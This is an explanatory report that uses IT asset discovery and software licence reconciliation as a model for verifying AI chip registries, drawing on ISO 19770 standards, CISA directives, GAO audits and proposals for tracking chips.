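# IT asset discovery and licence reconciliation as a model for verifying AI chip inventories

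## IT asset management, AI accelerators and chip registries

IT asset management (ITAM) is the practice of recording and controlling an organisation's hardware, software and licences from purchase to disposal. Much of the work is comparing the software that automated tools find on a company's machines with the licences the company owns. AI governance researchers have proposed a chip registry, which would record the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems. The registry would depend heavily on what AI developers and cloud companies report about their own equipment, so whoever keeps it would need a way to check those reports. Software licensing offers one possible model, because companies and vendors have long experience of checking installed software against licence records.

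### Why companies count software

A company that buys a design program usually gets an entitlement rather than ownership. An entitlement is a right to use the software under a licence, which may limit the number of users or machines. Because copying the program onto another machine costs nothing, the number of copies in use and the number paid for tend to diverge without anyone intending it. This can happen when staff leave, servers move to other departments, or a technician clones a machine along with everything on it.

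The drift costs money in either direction. Suppose a firm has 500 entitlements for the design program and finds it on 620 machines. It owes the vendor for 120 copies, and the vendor may well find out, because software vendors regularly audit their customers, according to ITAM Standards' *ISO/IEC 19770-1*, an introduction to the international standard for IT asset management. If the firm finds the program on only 380 machines, it is paying for 120 unused entitlements, which it can give to new staff instead of buying more. Counting also helps security, since an administrator cannot patch a program without knowing it is there.

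In IT asset management, "discovery" means automatically finding and listing installed hardware or software. Reconciliation means matching two records item by item and explaining every difference. Explaining the differences is often harder than matching the records. Of the firm's 120 surplus copies, thirty might be on dead laptops in a cupboard, and another contract might cover fifty more. Even sizeable organisations still do part of this by hand, and ITAM Standards concedes that the manual part does not scale.

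### Accelerators and who has them

An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Training a model consists largely of multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers, and an accelerator performs thousands of these operations at once, far more than an ordinary processor. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, named after the graphics chips they descend from), Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) and Amazon's Trainium series. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 on its release in 2022, and a single chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, as much as a countertop microwave.

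Accelerators work in groups. The DGX H100, a standard Nvidia server, holds eight of them, and the later GB200 NVL72 joins 72 in a single rack, a cabinet somewhat taller than a person. A data centre houses many such racks, with the power, cooling and network cabling they need. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) places about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at one campus in Indiana, but does not confirm that they were operating. Even at Nvidia's 72 to a rack, a million chips would fill nearly 14,000 racks, too many for an inspector to check every serial number by hand.

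Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips but have them made by TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that fabricates nearly all of the world's leading accelerators and packages them with memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Huawei is the main exception. US export controls restricted its access to TSMC, so it builds its Ascend chips through a separate supply chain, and Epoch AI estimates its share of 2025 chips at roughly 6%. The concentration at TSMC would help a registry, because records that began when chips left TSMC would cover most accelerators before any could go missing. The registry would still miss every chip that Huawei makes outside that supply chain, unless China took part.

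Nvidia and AMD sell their AI chips to outside customers, while Google and Amazon have mostly put theirs into their own data centres, although Anthropic was planning to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

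A chip's owner, holder and user may be three different organisations. The holder is the organisation that has physical charge of the chip, whether or not it also owns or uses it. A tenant is a customer who uses a holder's chips remotely, normally by renting them through a cloud service. For example, Colossus 1, for a time the largest AI data centre in the world, belongs to SpaceXAI, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user.

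### How many accelerators there are

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by the end of 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66% of the computing capacity. The total for late 2026 must be a good deal higher. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, some 65% more than in the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That implies about 1.3 million new chips in six months from one designer. By computing power, 72% of the chips sold since 2022 have ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

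These figures are good enough for economic analysis but not for a registry. Epoch AI's researchers work from company earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports, because chip companies do not consistently disclose exact sales. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. The researchers aim to count chips that are delivered and ready for installation, which may take more time to come online, and they do not subtract chips that have gone out of service. The number shipped, 20 million, is therefore slightly different from the number in use. An outsider can learn from such work roughly how many accelerators exist and which companies bought most of them, but not which chip is in which rack.

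If recent growth continues, a registry that recorded only new chips, and never traced the old ones, would still cover most of the world's AI computing power within a few years. The computing capacity that chip designers add each quarter has been doubling about every nine months since 2024. Epoch AI notes that even if no chip ever wore out, those shipped in the past two years would have far more computing power than all older ones combined.

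### What a chip registry would be for

A chip registry is a record, kept by or for a public authority, of which accelerators exist, who holds them and where. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a ledger that auditors could search for missing chips. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in the magazine Asterisk in 2023, proposed that the registry also track damaged and retired chips. The writer thought a government agency would most likely run the registry, but that an international agency, an industry association or an independent watchdog could also do so.

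Advocates have three uses in mind, of which enforcing export controls is the most politically pressing. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that smugglers have diverted hundreds of thousands of chips even though the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. American policymakers therefore want to know where exported chips physically are. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was still negotiating in November 2026 as part of the annual defence bill, would require exported chips to carry or be covered by a security mechanism. The committee text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved site as one permitted mechanism, a task familiar to IT asset managers.

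The second use is domestic oversight of AI developers. A government that requires safety measures for training very capable models can punish a violation only if it learns of it, and large collections of chips show where such training could happen. The United States tried a modest version of this with an executive order in October 2023, which told companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of their large clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A registry for this purpose would have to cover more than the best-known laboratories, because Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

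Finally, a registry could help states check compliance with an international agreement on AI. Sastry and colleagues note that arms control treaties often depend on each side being able to show that it is complying. They cite the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles created political pressure for an American build-up. Shared knowledge of who has how many accelerators might help governments avoid repeating that mistake, although Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that openness could make a race worse in some cases. They also worry about the harm a registry could do if the wrong people obtained it, since a full account of a country's computing power would attract both commercial and foreign spies.

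These uses put different parties under suspicion. The typical export-control offender is a buyer or reseller who wants to hide where the chips go after the sale, while the manufacturer has no obvious need to falsify its own records. In domestic oversight, the suspect may be the holder or the tenant, but courts can compel either to disclose its records. Under an international agreement, the suspect may be a government, which could tell its companies what to declare and refuse to admit inspectors. A check that catches smugglers may therefore be of very little use against a state.

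### Declarations and verification

A declared inventory is the list of chips that a holder reports to the registry. It may be false, out of date or carelessly compiled. Verification means checking the list against evidence that does not rest on the holder's word alone.

If a holder declares 10,000 chips at one site but the manufacturer recorded shipping 10,400 there, comparing the two numbers reveals a gap of 400 but not the reason for it. The missing chips may be in crates on the loading dock, back at the factory for repair, or in another country, so someone has to check. If the holder had supplied both numbers, their agreement would not be evidence that the declaration was accurate, because the holder could have copied one from the other.

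Sastry and colleagues write that computing power is an attractive target for policy partly because it can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". That seems fair for a single open rack. Elsewhere in the paper, they say more cautiously that reporting could give a regulator assurance if it became trustworthy and were combined with other mechanisms, such as external auditing. This more cautious statement is the better guide for private buildings full of commercially sensitive equipment.

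Licence reconciliation is a possible model for such auditing, but the analogy has yet to be tested and may fail. Writers on chip registries usually cite other precedents. The Asterisk essay mentions fissile material, company shares and cars, and Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to uranium.

When licence reconciliation is used as a model for chip verification, the registry takes the place of the company's licence records, and the chips that an inspector or automated tool finds take the place of the installed programs. A registered chip that nobody can find is a missing device, and a chip found without a registry entry is an unregistered device, much like a copy of a program that nobody paid for. The analogy is loose, because a licence entitlement is only a permission, and a company that leaves one unused has wasted some money but wronged nobody. A registry entry is a claim that a physical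 object exists in a certain place, so the object's absence is itself grounds for suspicion. A company running discovery on its own machines also generally wants an accurate result, if only to stop overpaying, while a chip holder with something to hide does not.

A registry's keeper would need answers to five questions, and the analogy is useful only so far as it helps with them:

1. Is the count right?
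2. Is each chip the one recorded?
3. Is it where the record says?
4. Is anything left out?
5. Who uses it?

Software practice looks most helpful for counting chips, since discovery tools are built to count things too numerous to count by hand. At a site with a million chips, a one per cent error is ten thousand chips, so a registry's operators would have to decide early how much error to accept.

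Counting accelerators does not detect substitution, since a holder could sell a hundred new ones, fill the empty slots with old ones, and still report the correct total. Manufacturers already mark advanced chips with unique numbers that are relatively hard to remove, according to the Asterisk essay, but a number typed into a spreadsheet is not evidence of which chip is in the slot. Attestation is meant to provide that evidence through a signed response from the chip that proves its identity and the state of its firmware.

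Location matters more for chips than it usually does for software, because export controls depend on which country a chip is in. An inspector can check a chip's location in person. The main remote method is ping-based location verification, which times a chip's signed reply to a trusted server to set an upper limit on the distance between them.

It is harder to verify that a declaration is complete. An inspector could confirm that every chip on a holder's list is genuine and in its place, yet learn nothing about a warehouse that the list omits. Outside observers can help to some extent. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* publicly tracked 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Most of the rest is presumably in ordinary buildings that nobody has examined yet, but such buildings would also be a sensible place to hide chips.

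A registry of chip holders could be correct in every entry and still mislead a regulator who wanted to know which companies can train the most capable models, because it would not record who uses the chips. OpenAI rents nearly all the hardware it uses from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate that OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, more than any other developer in the comparison. A registry that listed only owners and holders would have attributed almost none of that computing power to OpenAI.

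## How companies discover installed software and reconcile it with licences

Large organisations struggle to produce a count of their own software that they can defend, even though they have detailed standards and good tools for counting it, control the machines, and usually want the right answer.

### What the standards specify

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the 19770 series, the main standards for IT asset management. Part 1 covers how an organisation runs its asset management, Part 2 covers how to label installed software, and Part 3 covers how to record entitlements.

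In Part 1, ISO/IEC (2017) sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, records and internal checks an organisation uses to manage its IT assets. Part 1 builds on ISO 55001, a general asset management standard that mainly covers physical assets. Software needs extra controls because people can copy it and it comes with licence terms, so Part 1 adds requirements on copying and distribution, audit trails of changes, and holding too few or too many licences. It also offers optional tiers of objectives. ISO/IEC considers the basic tier, "trustworthy data", the most important for most organisations that use software.

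Conformity with Part 1 is limited evidence of what software a company has or whether it is licensed. The organisation decides which of its assets the system covers, so a conforming system for office laptops is no evidence about the servers in a subsidiary. The standard also specifies outcomes rather than methods, so two conforming organisations can use different tools that miss different things. A conforming company may also have too few licences. Klos (2008), who led the drafting of Part 2, made this point in *SAM Standard (ISO/IEC 19770)* about an early edition, which listed 70 things for a company to manage. Klos explained that a company with mature processes for all 70 would know whether it was compliant for every title, but could still be non-compliant. It would know this only if discovery had found every copy.

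Part 2 of the standard (ISO/IEC, 2015) defines the software identification tag, a small file that identifies a program in a standard, machine-readable form. Normally the publisher creates the tag, the installer puts it in a folder alongside the program, and uninstalling the program removes the tag. A discovery tool can read the tag instead of guessing the product from file names. Only the tag's creator may change it, so a customer who wants to add information, such as licence details for a particular user, creates a supplemental tag that refers to the original.

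A publisher can sign its tags digitally so that readers can detect tampering, but signing is optional. If a program has no tag, a discovery tool may create one, but that tag only records the tool's own identification of the program in a standard format. A tag conforms to Part 2 if its data follows the prescribed structure, whether or not the contents are true. Tags help an honest customer identify software, but someone could delete a tag and keep the program, so a missing tag is poor evidence that the software is absent.

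Part 3, the counterpart for purchases, defines a standard file for an entitlement (ISO/IEC, 2016). The file records the rights, their limits and the metric, which is the unit the licence counts, such as users or devices. Further records can show that the owner has allocated, transferred or consolidated entitlements, or that they have been revoked. The original licence documents take legal precedence over the file. ISO/IEC encourages the file's creator to include data that software can process, but does not require every term to be automatically measurable. For example, the file could include a condition such as "for teaching only", which no scanner could check.

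A tool can use identifiers in the two kinds of file to match an installed title to its entitlements, as Klos describes. Parts 2 and 3 leave the overall reconciliation process to Part 1, which leaves the methods to the organisation. ISO/IEC (2025) has since published 144 pages of guidance on implementing Part 1, but much of the practical work still depends on the choice of tools and the people who run them.

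All three parts are fairly old but current. ISO/IEC confirmed the 2017 edition of Part 1 in 2024 and added a short amendment on climate action. It confirmed the 2015 edition of Part 2 in 2021, although a review that has closed could lead to a revision. It has also confirmed Part 3, which is still in its first edition.

The newer Part 6 comes closer to what a chip registry needs. It defines a hardware identification tag, which does for equipment what Part 2 does for software (ISO/IEC, 2024). A registry could use this format for its entries, but it would still need its own way of finding the equipment, because ISO/IEC again leaves discovery to Part 1.

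### How discovery works

Discovery involves two jobs, finding the machines and listing what is on them. *BOD 23-01*, a binding directive that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued to federal civilian agencies in October 2022, treats them separately because they need different kinds of access. Finding a machine usually requires no special permission, but listing its programs and settings generally requires an administrator's credentials or software on the machine.

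The simplest way to find machines is to send a short message to every address in a range and note which ones answer. CISA warns that this is feasible only on smaller networks that use IPv4, the older system of internet addresses. A single standard subnet in IPv6, the newer system, has 2⁶⁴ addresses, so scanning one at a million addresses a second would take more than half a million years. Large organisations therefore also use logs, network traffic and the records of systems that already manage the machines.

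The most complete list of software comes from an agent, a small program that runs permanently on each machine. It reads the operating system's list of installed programs, searches folders for program files and identification tags, and may note which programs are running. It sends the results to a central server whenever the machine is online, so a laptop can report from a hotel. But someone has to install the agent first, so a machine that the IT department does not know about will not have one.

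Agentless discovery requires no extra software on each machine. A central server logs in to each machine in turn with an administrator's account and runs much the same queries. This suits old servers and machines whose owners refuse extra software. If the account does not work on a machine, the server can detect only what is visible from outside. This is usually the address, perhaps the operating system, and any services that accept connections, so the server would miss a drawing program that accepts none.

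Companies can also monitor network traffic passively. A sensor receives a copy of the traffic passing through a network switch, or collects the switch's summaries of which addresses exchanged data. The sensor sends nothing to the machines, so it cannot disturb delicate equipment. It also detects unregistered devices. Companies can sometimes infer that a program is installed when a machine contacts the publisher's update server. Encryption hides most other evidence of installed software, and a program that never uses the network leaves no trace in the traffic.

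Many servers are virtual machines, which are software imitations of a computer that share one physical server. A discovery tool can query the virtualisation platform that runs them for a list of its virtual machines, including those that are switched off. The list shows which physical server hosts each one. This matters because some per-processor licences require entitlements for every processor in the physical server, even if the program runs on a small virtual machine. The platform does not usually list the programs inside each machine, so the tool still needs an agent or a login to find them.

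Most data-centre servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer with its own network connection, which administrators use to restart a crashed server or check its temperature. It works even when the main processors are off, as long as the server has mains power. A discovery tool can retrieve a hardware list from it, often with serial numbers. The controller rarely has a list of installed software, so in licence work it is mainly useful for confirming that a server exists and counting its processors.

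The management controller may be the most useful of these sources for accelerators, since the parts it lists can include the accelerators in the server. But the holder would run the controller and its network, so the controller's reports would be only as trustworthy as the holder unless the chips could prove their own identity. Access is also an obstacle, because administrators normally keep controllers on a restricted network, since an attacker who reaches one may gain control of the server. CISA issued a separate directive in June 2023 about management interfaces exposed to the internet.

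### What each method misses

Three common conditions defeat some methods and not others.

| Method | Machine switched off | Isolated network | No credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed agent | Last report only, possibly old | Nothing, unless a server inside collects reports | Works, if someone has already installed the agent |
| Remote login | Nothing | Nothing, unless the scanner is inside | Address and visible services at most |
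| Passive reading of traffic | Nothing | Nothing, unless a sensor is inside | Finds devices but few programs |
| Virtualisation platform | Virtual machine still appears | Nothing, unless the tool can reach the platform | Nothing |
| Management controller | Hardware list, if the server has mains power | Nothing, unless the tool can reach the controller | Little or nothing |

Combining methods closes some of these gaps. CISA notes that a device can drop out of a management tool through inactivity, after which the organisation has to discover it again. A traffic sensor may well detect the device when it next connects. But none of the methods in the table can detect a switched-off desktop computer in a laboratory with no agent on it, so someone has to find it in person.

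CISA observes that organisations wrongly describe many networks as "air-gapped", meaning physically cut off from all others, when they connect through some intermediate system. The directive covers these connected networks and exempts the truly isolated ones. To inventory an isolated network, a company has to put a scanner inside and carry the results out, or rely on a list compiled by hand.

The directive also leaves out containers, which are packaged programs that may run for only a few minutes and can start and finish between two scans. It leaves out online services managed by another company too. These may leave nothing on the customer's machines but a browser bookmark, so the customer has to ask the supplier who has an account.

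Coverage is the share of relevant machines that discovery reaches. To measure it, a company must estimate how many machines it has, including undiscovered ones, which it can do by comparing two independent lists. Suppose agents report from 4,600 machines and a traffic sensor detects 4,000, of which 3,680 are also on the agents' list. The agents have reached 92% of the machines the sensor detected. If that rate holds throughout the company, the company has about 4,600 ÷ 0.92 = 5,000 machines, of which 400 have no working agent.

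Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The calculation assumes that a machine missing from one list is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. But a machine that is always off will be missing from both, so the true coverage in this example is probably below 92%.

### Turning findings into a licence count

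Discovery lists software under the names that appear on the machines, while purchase records often use other names. Before comparing the two, a company has to normalise them by translating every variant into one standard name. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, ran into inconsistent names when it asked 24 agencies for their most widely used products. GAO's *Federal Software Licenses* (2024) cites "Acrobat Pro" at one agency and "Acrobat Prof" at another. Entries for "Office 365 G3" and "Office 365 Suite" may have referred to the same product.

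Discovery tools usually normalise software names by matching them against a large catalogue of known names. If the catalogue wrongly merges the standard and professional editions of a program, a surplus of cheap licences may hide a shortage of expensive ones. If it treats two names for one edition as different products, the company will seem to have unlicensed copies of one and idle licences for the other.

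Bundles, in which a vendor sells several products as one purchase, add to the difficulty. The price may not be broken down by product. The Department of Energy told GAO that it had 177,953 licences for several Microsoft products, including Office 365, Teams and Visio, but could not give a figure for each. The Department of Housing and Urban Development listed about 180 Microsoft products without identifying the most widely installed.

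The company then has to remove duplicate records. An agent and a remote scan may both report the same laptop, once under its name and once under its network address. A machine with wired and wireless connections may have two addresses, and a rebuilt machine may get a new name while its old record stays in the database. Hardware serial numbers are a better basis for matching than names or addresses because they change less often. Cloned virtual machines can cause the opposite error, since they sometimes share an identifier, and a tool that relies on that identifier alone will merge two real installations into one.

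The company then works out what it is entitled to use, which may be less than the sum of its purchases. Its effective rights depend on its full licences, upgrades and maintenance agreements taken together, according to the vocabulary in Part 5 of the 19770 series (ISO/IEC, 2015). A firm that bought 500 full licences and later 500 upgrades can normally run 500 copies of the new version, not 1,000.

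Finally, the company matches installations to those rights, using the metric in each contract. One installation needs one entitlement under a per-device licence, but it could need 32 under one based on processor cores. A licence based on simultaneous users may allow thousands of installations if few people use the program at once. Licences priced by consumption need usage metering, which ISO/IEC covers in Part 4. The company also has to check the contracts for exceptions, such as permission to keep an idle backup copy.

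Carefully matching software to licences can save a lot of money. The State Department planned to spend about $1 million on Java until a review showed that its Oracle licences already included it, according to GAO. The Social Security Administration counted its own Microsoft server licences before a renewal and found Microsoft's figures too low. If it had accepted them, it would later have had to pay another $8.8 million to make up the difference.

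A count of licences can also mislead if it leaves out what each one costs. In May 2022, the Department of Energy added 203 Microsoft licences and dropped 4,400, yet its costs rose by $1.51 million, presumably because the new ones were much more expensive. A chip registry would have a similar problem if it recorded the number of accelerators at a site but not their models, since a new chip may have as much computing power as several old ones.

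### A worked example

Suppose the firm with about 5,000 machines owns 1,200 entitlements for an engineering program, each covering one installation. Discovery finds 1,310 installations, so on the raw figures the firm is 110 entitlements short.

| | Installations |
|---|---:|
| Found by discovery | 1,310 |
| Duplicate records | −60 |
| Backup copies that a standby right allows | −40 |
| Records of retired machines | −25 |
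| **Installations that need an entitlement** | **1,185** |
| Entitlements owned | 1,200 |
| **Surplus** | **15** |

The firm needs evidence for each deduction. For the 40 backup copies, it needs the clause that grants the standby right and proof that the copies are idle. For the 25 retired machines, it needs disposal records, since a machine that has stopped reporting may still be in use. It must also avoid deducting the same record twice. If 10 of the 60 duplicates were also among the 25 retired machines, the correct deduction would be 115 rather than 125, and the surplus would shrink to 5.

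The surplus also depends on discovery having reached every machine. If coverage was 92% and the 400 machines without a working agent carry the program as often as the others, the firm needs 1,185 ÷ 0.92, or about 1,288 entitlements. Those 400 machines would hold about 103 more installations, leaving the firm 88 entitlements short.

With a surplus of 15 licences, the firm has enough only if coverage is at least 1,185 ÷ 1,200, or 98.75%. This means the firm is short if more than 15 of the 400 unseen machines have the program. The easiest way to find out is to visit a random sample of those machines, if the firm can locate them.

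The machines that discovery missed may well differ from the rest. If they are mostly in reception areas and meeting rooms, very few will have an engineering program. If they are workstations that engineers set up for themselves, the program could be twice as common on them as elsewhere, and the firm would be about 191 licences short. In an honest company, such differences arise from accident and habit, but someone who wanted to hide installations could choose which machines discovery missed. Dividing by 0.92 would then not show what was on them. The same would be true of a holder who wanted to hide chips.

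### How complete real inventories are

Companies seldom publish the results of their reconciliations, so much of the public evidence comes from the US government. From April 2023, CISA required federal civilian agencies to run automated discovery of machines every seven days, covering at least all the IPv4 addresses they use. Agencies also had to start checking every discovered machine for security weaknesses every 14 days and track their coverage. If CISA requested an extra scan of particular machines, an agency had to be able to start it within 72 hours.

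CISA requires agencies to start a new check every 14 days but not to finish it within that time, because checking a large organisation may take longer. The directive does not cover software management, national security systems, or some defence and intelligence systems. It is better evidence of what a government thought it could reasonably demand than of what agencies achieved.

In a 2014 audit of 24 agencies, GAO found that most had inadequate policies for managing software licences. By October 2023, the agencies had carried out 133 of its 136 recommendations. GAO then checked whether nine of them could tell if they had bought too many or too few licences. It grouped the 24 agencies by the size of their IT budgets and picked the three in each group that devoted the largest share to software. For each agency's five most widely used licences, it asked for evidence that the agency tracked the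 licences in use and regularly compared them with purchase records.

| Activity | Fully met | Partially met | Not met |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tracking licences in use | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Comparing them with purchase records | 0 | 5 | 4 |

None of the nine agencies could fully show either, even though the government as a whole had adopted nearly all of GAO's earlier advice. The nine were not a random sample. "Not met" meant that an agency had given GAO no evidence of addressing any part of the activity. GAO judged documents and did not search machines for missing copies, so the audit does not measure coverage, and an agency with poor paperwork might still have had roughly the right number of licences. But an organisation that cannot document its count would have trouble defending it to a vendor or any other outsider.

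Automation alone did not solve the problem. The State Department had a discovery tool that produced reports on all five of its most widely used licences, but officials told GAO in October 2023 that they were still improving the data to show accurately what the department had bought and deployed. NASA had no central tool, and its inspector general found that the agency had spent about $15 million over five years on unused licences.

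The Justice Department's method for Microsoft licences was closer to what a chip registry would do. Once a year, its central IT office asked each part of the department to update a spreadsheet with its licence count, then checked the spreadsheet against usage reports from Microsoft. The office compared a holder's declaration with a supplier's records without visiting the machines, but the two sources at least came from different organisations. GAO gave the department only partial credit because the department had not made the same comparison for its other four most widely used licences.

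Progress since then has been slow. GAO made 18 recommendations to the nine agencies in January 2024, and two years later it had not closed any of them. It listed six as partially addressed and the other 12 as open. Several agencies had written new procedures but had not shown that they followed them. The Justice Department, for example, had provided evidence of tracking its Oracle licences but not its other licences.

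Incomplete inventories have still been useful, because a company can save money by finding some of its idle licences even if it never finds the rest. Agencies reported about $4.6 billion in savings from better licence management between 2014 and May 2025, according to GAO's *VA Software Asset Management* (2026), an audit of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA).

The VA's experience also shows how hard it is to know that an inventory is complete. Nextgov's *VA now has '100% visibility' into its software license inventory, official says* (May 2025) reported a claim that GAO contradicted 14 months later. GAO found that the VA had not begun using its central licence inventory until March 2026, and that its IT office still lacked complete visibility of the software the department was acquiring. The official may have meant only the licences that the IT office managed, since the inventory project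 began with those and expanded to the whole department during 2025.

Much of the VA's difficulty came from its purchase records. Its hospitals and programmes had long bought their own software without having to report it centrally, and the details were scattered across many systems. By April 2026, the department had identified about 4,500 different titles on its laptops and other endpoints, but its IT office did not have all the department's software agreements, so it could not fully reconcile the two.

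## What a chip registry would record

The Department of Veterans Affairs could not fully reconcile its software because nobody had kept a central record of what its hospitals bought. A chip registry could avoid that problem for new accelerators, since only a few companies design them and could register each one before it reaches a customer. The registry's operator would have to decide what to record about each chip, which later events to track, and who must report them.

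### The record for one chip

The published proposals describe a chip's registry entry only loosely. None of those covered here lists every field, but together they suggest a record with eight fields.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A number that belongs to this chip and no other |
| Model | The product name, which determines its computing power |
| Maker | The company that designed the chip and ordered its manufacture |
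| Owner | The organisation with legal title |
| Holder | The organisation with physical charge |
| Site | The address, and ideally the hall and rack |
| Status | In stock, in transit, installed, under repair, lost or destroyed |
| Date | When the latest change happened, and when someone reported it |

A chip's identifier, model and maker never change. When another field changes, the registry's keeper should add a new line rather than overwrite the old one, so that an auditor can see who had the chip before. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international tracking system that would keep such a history in a tamper-resistant database, along with each chip's declared purpose. The purpose would be hard to verify, because an inspector cannot learn how a chip is used just by finding it. A licence term that limits a program to teaching is hard to verify for the same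 reason.

The keeper also has to decide what counts as one chip. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, for example, contain two pieces of silicon in one package. If the maker numbers packages and a holder counts pieces, the holder will seem to have twice as many chips as the maker sold. The package is probably the best unit, because nobody can split it without destroying it. An entry could also give the serial number of the server the chip is in, but a repair may move the chip to another server.

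Sastry and colleagues consider it an open question how to add a physical identifier to a chip cheaply without damaging it. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a basic serial number will not be secure against someone trying to cheat.

The most detailed register proposed so far is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would have each country list the location, type and quantity of its chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers "where available", and the connections between them. The connections affect whether the chips can train a model together. The phrase "where available" allows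 for older equipment, but an entry without identifiers gives only the number of chips and can't be matched to individual ones.

### From factory to scrap

The table traces the typical history of a hypothetical accelerator, serial number 0417, which its maker finishes in March 2027. No proposal says who should report every event, so the last column names the parties that seem best placed to report each one.

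| Date | Event | Owner | Holder | Site | Status | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2027 | Manufacture | Maker | Packaging plant | Taiwan | In stock | Maker, plant |
| May 2027 | Sale | Server builder | Server builder | Mexico | In stock | Maker, server builder |
| Jul 2027 | Sale and installation | Cloud company | Data-centre operator | Ohio | Installed | Server builder, operator |
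| Feb 2028 | Move | Cloud company | Data-centre operator | Texas | Installed | Operator |
| Sep 2028 | Fault | Cloud company | Repair centre | California | Under repair | Operator, repair centre |
| Jan 2029 | Resale | University | University | Spain | Installed | Cloud company, university |
| Jun 2032 | Destruction | None | None | None | Destroyed | University, recycler |

Counting would start at the factory. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a "chip directory" as part of a plan for verifying rules on AI training. At the time, fewer than two dozen plants could make sufficiently advanced chips, so Shavit thought it might be fairly easy to establish how many they made. The silicon wafers then go to other companies for cutting and packaging, a less concentrated part of the industry. If a batch disappeared on the way, Shavit would make its last holder responsible.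 The packaging plant would also have to account for chips that fail testing.

The seller and the buyer should each report a sale. The ledger that Sastry and colleagues describe relies on the seller, who no longer has the chip. If the buyer also has to confirm delivery, the registry's keeper can spot a shipment that left the maker and never arrived. If chip 0417 were sent to Mexico and the buyer didn't confirm delivery, the keeper would notice within weeks, while the lorry driver and the warehouse staff still remembered the shipment.

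From July 2027, the chip's owner and holder are different companies, because the cloud company rents space in another company's building. If a registry listed only owners, an inspector might go to the cloud company's head office. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposes requiring the owner to arrange the inspection with whoever has the chip.

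Repairs would probably generate most of the reports. CNAS estimates that about 5% of Nvidia's A100s, an older accelerator, fail each year in heavy use. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace 500 a year. Each replacement changes two records, one for the failed chip and one for the chip that takes its slot. The site's total stays the same, so a holder who reported only totals would not report the replacement.

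Under the draft treaty, countries would update their registers at least every 90 days. The same site would replace about 120 chips in that time. An inspector who relied on the register alone and arrived just before an update could find about 120 missing chips and 120 unregistered ones at an honest company. Transfer notices would explain most of these discrepancies, because the draft also requires countries to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer and wait for approval. That rule would be awkward for a company that has a faulty chip to return almost every day, so it would presumably return them in batches.

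The seller in the January 2029 resale is American, so the United States could require it to report the sale. If the Spanish university then sold the chip to a firm in Turkey, neither party would be American. Convergence Analysis, a research group that assessed a chip registration policy before the 2024 US election, found no American precedent for making two foreign organisations report a transfer between them. The United States could threaten to stop American suppliers, including suppliers of future chips, from selling to anyone who refused to report. Convergence Analysis expected allies to resist this as an overreach of American power and surveillance.

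Disposal gives a chip holder an easy way to cheat, because the holder can report that a chip has gone to the recycler and secretly sell it. A company needs disposal records to deduct retired computers from its licence count, and a chip holder would need stronger evidence. Under the draft treaty, a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until international officials certify its destruction, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission. Shavit suggests a less strict rule, under which inspectors could investigate an owner who reported a large number of chips as lost or destroyed beyond recognition.

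### What takes the place of the entitlement

A licence sets an upper limit on installations, so a firm with 1,200 entitlements and 1,185 installations has complied. Under a chip registry, the holder has to explain a shortfall as well as a surplus. If the registry lists 1,200 chips at a site and an inspector finds 1,185, the other 15 are somewhere else, perhaps with a smuggler. If the inspector finds 1,215, at least 15 have arrived without a record, possibly from another site or from a supplier outside the registry.

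Even a count of exactly 1,200 chips would not show that the inventory matches the registry. Any spare licence can cover any copy of a program, but each registry entry refers to one particular chip. A licence-style test would check only that an inspector found no more chips than were registered. To verify the registry, the inspector must find exactly the chips that are registered.

Nuclear material accountancy is a closer precedent than licence reconciliation for handling discrepancies, because nuclear plant operators must explain gains as well as losses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to regulate AI through its chips, compares it to a registry that follows each chip from fabrication to destruction. Software practice still helps with finding equipment and matching names, but the standard licence auditors use for a good result is too lenient for chips.

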